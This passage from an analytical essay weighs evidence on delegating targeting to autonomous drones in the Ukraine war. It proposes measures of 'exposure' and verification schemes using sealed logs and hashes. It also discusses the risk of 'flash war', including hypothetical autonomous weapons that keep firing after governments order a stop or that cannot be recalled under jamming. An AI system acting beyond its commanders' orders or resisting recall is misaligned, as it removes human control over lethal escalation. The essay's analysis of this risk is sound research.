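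### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Another difficulty in counting drones across a whole war is deciding what to count. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025. If we treat the Molniya-2 as the type with homing, these 2,600 launches support several different estimates of how much autonomy was in use.

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Types of drone with homing | One of two (50%) |
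| Launches of a type with homing | 2,200 of 2,600 (85%) |
| Attacks in which homing steered the drone | Unknown |
| Launches in which software is known to have chosen the target | None |

Even the first row is debatable, because Lancets have some guidance software of their own. If that software counts as homing, the first two rows both become 100 per cent.

The third row would be the most useful for judging how much armies rely on homing, but the launch figures don't provide it. www1.ru (2025) took them from a Telegram channel called Military Informant, and adds that some Molniyas now fly on a fibre-optic cable while others carry smaller drones. A pilot with a cable rarely needs homing, and a carrier may not attack anything itself. The published numbers are compatible with homing having taken over in one Molniya launch in ten, which would be 220 drones or 8 per cent of the 2,600, or in nine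 out of ten, which would be 76 per cent.

The long-range Shahed drones show the same problem with official data. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, 17.27 per cent of all Shahed-type launches in December 2025 resulted in hits. Counting only drones with warheads, and not decoys, the figure was 28.21 per cent. Both figures use the same number of hits, which implies that about 39 per cent of the launches were decoys. A newspaper could accurately report either figure and leave its readers with quite different impressions.

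### Exposure as a measure

None of these units measures exposure, the time that opposing weapons spend within reach of each other while both are in autonomous modes and have authority to attack each other. Multiplying the number of weapons on one side by the number on the other, and then by the hours they spend in this state, gives the total in pair-hours. If one Harpy approaches one air defence battery in automatic mode, and each can attack the other for three minutes, the exposure is 0.05 pair-hours. Two swarms of ten drones that face each other for six minutes produce ten pair-hours, as much as 200 of those Harpy attacks.

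Counting pair-hours gives every pair equal weight, but some pairs may be more dangerous than others. Drones in a swarm that shares information could react to one shot as a single unit, or each could react separately and make things worse. Reporting the number of separate encounters as well would be sensible.

With that number, we could also judge how much a peaceful record proves. If *n* independent encounters pass without runaway escalation, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance per encounter is below 3/*n*. At that confidence, 30 quiet encounters would rule out a risk above about 10 per cent, and 300 would rule out one above about 1 per cent. Encounters between the same two software versions aren't really independent, so the true upper limits on the risk would be higher.

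Ukraine's air defences are bringing autonomous machines closer to this kind of contact. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In July 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported on another interceptor, the Litavr, which its developers describe as fully autonomous and able to take off and chase a drone by itself. Censor.NET reported that STING interceptors had shot down a V2U. Because a V2U can't fire back, this would not have added to exposure even if an interceptor had chosen the target without a person.

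Exposure would begin to accumulate if both sides fielded autonomous interceptors and allowed them to attack each other. Interceptors already attack small drones, so this might take little more than adding the enemy's interceptors to their target list. Anyone who wants early notice of such a change should therefore record one-sided contacts too.

### Where the data could come from

Logs would be the best source. A drone's own log is usually destroyed with it, but a control station can record when the pilot marked a target, when the link failed and which mode was on. These entries would supply most of the four measures. For a weapon without a link, the mission file loaded before launch would show what the crew specified.

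Some of these records already exist. According to VTC News, documents from the Bumblebee's maker recorded more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. Hromadske's *Ukrainian drones hit 66,500 Russian targets in September, up 10.8% from August* (2025) reports the Ukrainian commander-in-chief's total for that month, including 39,200 targets hit by one-way attack drones. The published total doesn't separate drones that people flew all the way to the target from those that software guided. Since the army already counts strikes in this much detail, it could probably also record how each drone was controlled.

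Software recovered from wreckage can fill part of the gap for the other side's weapons. The lists of object types that investigators found in Zaporizhzhia are direct evidence of what people told a drone to look for, but Russia could block this access by encrypting its modules. Hardware is harder to hide but reveals less. Bondar identified 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems. Russian specialists also study captured drones and have written two reports on a damaged Bumblebee.

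Launch and interception records show when opposing machines were near each other, which at least sets an upper limit on exposure. Their totals are less reliable than their precision suggests. For September 2025, ABC News' *Russian drone, missile attacks on Ukraine set new record in September* (2025) used Ukrainian air force data to count 5,636 Russian drones. Kyiv Independent's *Russia launched almost 6,900 drones at Ukraine in September, Syrskyi says* gives the commander-in-chief's figure, which is more than a fifth higher. The two may have counted different kinds of drone, and neither total shows who chose the targets.

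Only armed forces have access to all three kinds of data, and even they can't calculate exposure alone. Ukraine knows whether its own interceptors were allowed to attack without approval, but it doesn't know the settings of the Russian drones those interceptors met. Manufacturers know what their software can do and sometimes receive flight data. Journalists, UN panels and independent investigators mostly have to work from wreckage and video.

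### Secrecy and proposals for verification

Armies have good reasons to keep control settings secret. If Russian troops knew that a certain drone flew its last ten minutes without a link, they could stop jamming it and put out decoys instead. These reasons weaken with time, since software changes every few months. Totals published a year late, with no locations or model names, would reveal much less and still allow a rough estimate of exposure.

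An article in The Cipher Brief proposes that armed forces record, for each type of mission, where in the process people are involved and why. They would also keep logs, review incidents and regularly check how often people overrule the software. Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and the article recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under such a load as a warning sign. These internal measures are useful, but an armed force could adopt them all without telling outsiders anything.

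Fujimoto and Benz consider what adversaries could verify about each other. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked like it from outside, so inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test, because no physical measurement can reveal in advance how a model will behave, and methods for examining a neural network's inner workings aren't mature enough to convince all experts. As an alternative, they discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

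Their comparison is right about target selection but too pessimistic about vetoes. A drone that sends video to a pilot by radio emits a signal that the other side can detect. Radio silence, like that of the drones in Zaporizhzhia, can therefore help show that nobody had a radio link to stop the attack, though it doesn't prove that software chose the target.

A 2013 proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann might reduce the conflict between secrecy and verification. Armed forces would keep sealed records of how people controlled each attack. A government would give an outside body only a *hash* of each record, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The outside body could not learn anything about the weapon from the hash. After a disputed attack, the government could open that one record, and inspectors could check that it matched the hash.

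A hash can't show that the original record was accurate, and a government with something to hide could refuse to open the file. The scheme would be most useful after a real accident, when a government wants to convince its opponent that nobody ordered the attack. Because inspectors would need time to examine the record, it could help leaders decide whether to retaliate but couldn't stop an exchange already under way between machines.

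## Does the gap support the sceptics or reflect immature technology?

People still choose the targets in most drone attacks. There are four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different as the software improves.

| Explanation | Why people still choose | What to expect as software improves |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance | Armed forces don't want to delegate | People keep choosing wherever a link to the weapon allows it |
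| Immaturity | The software isn't good enough | Armed forces delegate once it is, starting where they need it most |
| Outside restraint | Rules and public pressure hold armed forces back | Countries with looser rules pull ahead, and delegation jumps when a government drops a rule |
| Hidden autonomy | Software already chooses more targets than outsiders can see | Better investigations keep raising the count |

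### Jamming as a test

In Ukraine, autonomy has grown most where radio links fail. Russia's V2U drone stopped carrying a modem within a few months in 2025, and Ukrainian pilots hand control to software for the last stretch of an attack, where the signal is jammed. This pattern suggests that the gap reflects immature technology and how much armed forces need autonomy, since forces that were simply unwilling to delegate wouldn't do so as soon as jamming made it necessary.

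There is also direct evidence that the software wasn't ready. When Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces tested AI-assisted drones in battlefield conditions, the software often missed things that sharp-eyed pilots could see, one of their officers told Euromaidan Press. A programmer added that detection becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across. The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems was more optimistic. He said his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty and that the next version would match the best pilots. But that percentage is the model's confidence score, which can be high even when the identification is wrong.

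The evidence for reluctance comes from places where links work. Both armies adopted fibre-optic cable, which keeps a pilot in control, and by one account an operator approves the Hornet's targets over Starlink. However, armies may keep the pilot because a pilot sees better than the software, so human control over a working link will be good evidence of reluctance only once the software is as good as the pilot.

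Some reluctance also depends on reliability. An expert told UNN that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might make an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians, so an operator should first guide it to the target area. Better software would weaken that objection. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point, said that a human should make the final decision, which sounds more like an objection of principle. The customers of the South Korean sentry gun are probably the best evidence of reluctance, although they too were worried about mistakes. The manufacturer had already designed the gun to shoot without help, but they asked for a password and a human order to fire.

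Armed forces may also keep refusing a technology after it works. Horowitz calls this a "trust gap" and cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In a more recent survey, soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones with identical capabilities. So if commanders still insist on choosing targets after the software works, their reluctance may last only a few years.

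External rules explain less of the gap. If they were the main obstacle, Russia should be well ahead, because Ukraine's Defence Ministry prohibits full autonomy while Russia obstructed the talks in Geneva. But military experts told UNN that there was no fundamental technological difference between the two countries in military AI. Russia may have fielded more self-targeting drones, but Ukraine has reportedly tested them too.

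There is some evidence that fielded weapons are more autonomous than is publicly known. Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed the Crimean tests only after losing his post as defence minister. One expert quoted by UNN said that AI for target selection and recognition appears practically every time Ukrainian units publish footage of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. If he meant that software chooses which truck to hit, the usual descriptions of these drones badly understate their autonomy. But the same article also quotes the opposite view, that AI can't yet decide which vehicle to hunt, and footage of a strike rarely shows whether a person or software chose the target. Undisclosed facts can also mean that fewer autonomous weapons exist than reported, as with Kronshtadt's swarm, which apparently never worked.

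For small attack drones, immature technology and need therefore explain most of the pattern. Reluctance probably matters more for expensive weapons and for armed forces that aren't fighting for survival. Reluctance is hard to sustain in Ukraine because the country is short of soldiers, and a developer there expects autonomy to let one operator strike several targets at once. A shortage of pilots creates pressure to delegate even when nobody is jamming the control link.

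### The claim that delegation will stay limited

Jon Lindsay, who co-developed the theory of prediction and judgement, makes the best case for this claim in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). War at machine speed, he writes, is ten years away "and it always will be". Commercial AI succeeds where companies have plenty of data and agree on what they want, whereas war is rare, chaotic and full of disagreement about goals. Lindsay examines eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favouring machine learning, and finds that war complicates all of them. One is that what the software learns shouldn't change quickly, but if AI speeds up war, its training data will go out of date sooner.

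An enemy can speed this up on purpose. A Russia analyst quoted by Euromaidan Press said that after Operation Spiderweb, Russian crews put paint and tyres on their aircraft so that drones wouldn't recognise them.

Lindsay also returns to the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, which programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter to make. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would be too short for such repairs, and a clash between swarms would be even shorter. This gives generals a good reason not to delegate, and to expect trouble if they do.

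Paul Scharre replies, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that armed forces end up doing whatever works on the battlefield, as they did with tanks despite the cavalry's lack of enthusiasm. He agrees that American officers strongly believe in keeping people in the loop, but expects competition to push people out of it in at least some kinds of fighting.

Lindsay's argument is strong for command decisions, such as what a campaign is for or which losses are acceptable. It is weaker for a drone looking for trucks on a road, where the task is clear and thousands of drones record new footage every day. He accepts that military AI works on well-defined problems, and mentions loitering munitions among the systems already in use. A flash war could start from tasks as narrow as detecting an attack and returning fire.

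The gap so far doesn't show whether Lindsay or Scharre is right. Scharre thinks it may take several decades for the speed of war to exceed what people can handle, so both would have expected people to be choosing most targets in 2026.

### The claim that distance and reloading slow war down

The notes on Scharre's *Army of None* acknowledge that physical weapons are slower than trading programs. Weapons also run out. A program can place another order a millisecond later, but a one-way drone is gone after one attack, and a warship that has emptied its missile launchers usually has to return to port. Two swarms could destroy each other within minutes, but the exchange would then stop unless someone sent more weapons.

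One reply is that weapons are getting faster. The Center for Public Integrity's *Scary fast* reports that armed forces are developing missiles that travel at more than 15 times the speed of sound, which would cover 1,000 kilometres in under four minutes. It also predicts that electronic warfare, including fights between computers, will unfold at the speed of light.

Warning time can shrink even if missiles don't get much faster. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that hypersonic glide weapons don't fly much faster than intercontinental ballistic missiles, but they manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later. This can cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes down to less than ten. A government doesn't have to respond that quickly if its nuclear forces can survive the attack, but it may not be sure they can.

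Distance gives little protection against a short exchange between forces already in contact. Two swarms a kilometre apart, each flying towards the other at 100 kilometres an hour, meet in 18 seconds. The claim is still right that a long runaway exchange is unlikely, because the weapons within reach of each other would be used up. What happens after a short exchange depends on the governments involved.

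### The claim that leaders control escalation

Horowitz sets out the argument that leaders avoid tying their own hands because they want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. AI Frontiers makes a stronger claim about nuclear weapons, that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* reaches a similarly calm conclusion about war in general.

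Leaders have also shown that they can ignore the loss of a machine. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone, apparently Russian, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys. A government might therefore ignore a clash between two drone swarms if nobody died and the drones hadn't threatened anything vital.

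The crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023 are the closest thing to an experiment on this claim. All 29 players advised the same imaginary country, which had a nuclear-armed rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told they were unknown. The rival escalated over three rounds, from a crisis to a limited missile strike and then to conventional attacks on early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases.

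In the first round, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' responses. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. In this game, uncertainty about the rival's AI capabilities led players to make more diplomatic approaches.

That is mildly reassuring, but with only about 15 players in a group, the games could reliably detect only a very large difference. The designers had also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so no player could start or stop an escalation spiral. CSIS says nobody has properly tested the claims about AI and escalation, and it doesn't rule out a flash war.

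People who accept the warnings can point to RAND's 2020 war game, in which the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation. They can also cite Scharre, who notes that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will work out what that means in their situation. He isn't confident that AI would understand the consequences as soldiers do.

Leaders may also make worse decisions when a new weapon behaves unexpectedly. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that new technologies can disrupt policymakers' expectations and routines during a crisis. AI Frontiers expects the first direct clash between opposing military AI systems to happen in a crisis, because no country will reveal its real capabilities beforehand. It adds that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile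 Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days and had time to drop them.

The sceptics' best argument is that leaders stay in control, because a war between countries usually requires decisions that take hours or days. But to stop the fighting, leaders also need weapons that can receive the order. United Nations University points out that AI built into a weapon works best where the enemy disrupts communications, and that nobody can correct its errors during the mission. Jamming could therefore push armed forces towards the weapons that are hardest to call back.

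### What ten quiet years are worth

No flash war has happened so far, but how strongly that supports the sceptics depends on exposure, meaning how long opposing autonomous weapons have been in contact while authorised to fire on each other. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much exposure matters.

Suppose the alarmed view implies a 10 per cent chance of a flash war in each year of "full exposure", in which opposing autonomous weapons face each other as routinely as the warnings assume, while the sceptical view implies a 0.1 per cent chance. Someone undecided gives each view a 50 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that the risk is proportional to exposure, so that at 5 per cent of full exposure each view's yearly risk is one-twentieth as large.

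| | 5% of full exposure | Full exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk on the alarmed view | 0.5% | 10% |
| Yearly risk on the sceptical view | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten quiet years on the alarmed view | 95.1% | 34.9% |
| Chance of ten quiet years on the sceptical view | 99.95% | 99.0% |
| Belief in the sceptical view afterwards | 51% | 74% |

The last row is the chance of ten quiet years under the sceptical view, divided by the sum of the chances under both views. At low exposure, ten quiet years were likely under both views, so they hardly favour either. At 5 per cent exposure, belief in the sceptical view would reach 74 per cent only after about 210 quiet years.

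The argument from silence remains weak with different numbers. If the alarmed view implied a 50 per cent yearly risk at full exposure, ten quiet years at 5 per cent exposure would raise an undecided person's belief in the sceptical view only to 56 per cent. Actual exposure may be lower than 5 per cent, since opposing autonomous weapons have hardly ever met. At half a per cent exposure, with the original risks, their belief in the sceptical view would rise only to 50.1 per cent.

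### The rule of three

Under the statistical *rule of three*, the upper limit on the risk of an event that hasn't happened in *n* trials is about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it never happens in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

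The rule gives only a loose limit when the record is short. Ten years at full exposure without a flash war would give a limit of about 30 per cent a year (26 per cent if calculated exactly), which wouldn't rule out the alarmed view's 10 per cent. At 5 per cent exposure, ten years amount to half a year of full exposure, so the limit is three divided by a half, or six flash wars a year, which is higher than any rate that anyone believes.

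The larger problem is that nobody knows *n*. A trial could be a year, a crisis or a single encounter between two weapons, and armed forces keep secret the settings that would show which encounters count. None of the more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack American ships and aircraft was a real trial, because no Houthi software was set to fire back. The absence of a flash war in those attacks therefore does not support the estimate that the rule would suggest, a risk below 1.5 per cent per attack.

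Trials from one period may also be weak evidence about the next. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider how smaller wars can draw great powers into fighting each other. They count no such escalation during the Cold War, but argue that governments were managing a continuously high risk, sometimes barely. That depended partly on having hours to decide and on direct communication between the superpowers. If AI shortens the time to decide, the Cold War record will be a poor guide to future risk. Encounters between today's drones that don't escalate would also be a poor guide if later drones reacted faster.

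### Forecasts that the gap counts against

The gap is much better evidence against forecasts that delegation would be rapid and unavoidable. The 2015 open letter, in a passage quoted by IEET, a technology think tank, said autonomous weapons would become "ubiquitous and cheap for all significant military powers to mass-produce". By 2018, Allen and Husain were writing about "the age of hyperwar". Nobody can show that the letter's claim is wrong, but anyone who took it to mean that machines would soon choose most targets should now be less confident.

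Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 2015 a forecast of rapid delegation implied a 20 per cent chance that people would still be choosing most targets in 2026, and a forecast of slow delegation implied 80 per cent. Because people still choose most targets, someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely in 2015 should now give the slow one an 80 per cent chance. The same years barely change the odds of a flash war, because every drone attack gives some information about delegation but almost none gives any about machines fighting each other.

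The gap is evidence against calling the shift to autonomy "unavoidable" as well as "rapid". Both armies in Ukraine got around jamming by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable. However, cable doesn't help an armed force whose enemy decides faster than any pilot can, and that kind of competition has hardly begun outside air defence.

Some people who warned about escalation also partly predicted the gap. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns of both poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and unanticipated escalation. Commanders have reason to delegate less to unreliable weapons, and those who delegate anyway are a cause for concern.

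### Observations that would shift the balance

The best evidence for reluctance would be if software found targets as well as experienced pilots in an independent test, yet units with working links and too few pilots still had people choose targets for several years afterwards. It would take several years to tell because of the trust gap. If units instead stopped requiring human approval of targets within months of such a test, even over good links, immature technology would have been the main obstacle. A jump in autonomous attacks soon after the Pentagon loosened Directive 3000.09 would suggest that rules had mattered more than they seem to now.

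An army's response to an accident would also be informative. Horowitz warns of "adoption backsliding", in which early accidents turn an organisation against a whole technology. If a self-targeting drone killed its own side's soldiers and the army fixed the fault and kept using it, that would suggest the army had few objections in principle. If the army instead returned to human approval and kept it after the fix, the sceptics' view of delegation would look stronger.

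A real test of flash war would come from autonomous interceptors with permission to attack each other. A few hundred encounters between them that passed without incident would support the sceptics more than the whole record so far. A clash that both governments chose to ignore would support the claim about leaders' control. If the machines kept firing after both governments had ordered them to stop, that would be strong evidence against the claim, even if the fighting ended when the drones ran out.

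Evidence could move opinion towards the alarmed view much faster than towards the sceptical one. In the invented example, a flash war is 100 times as likely if the alarmed view is right, whatever the level of exposure, so a single flash war would make an undecided person about 99 per cent confident in the alarmed view.
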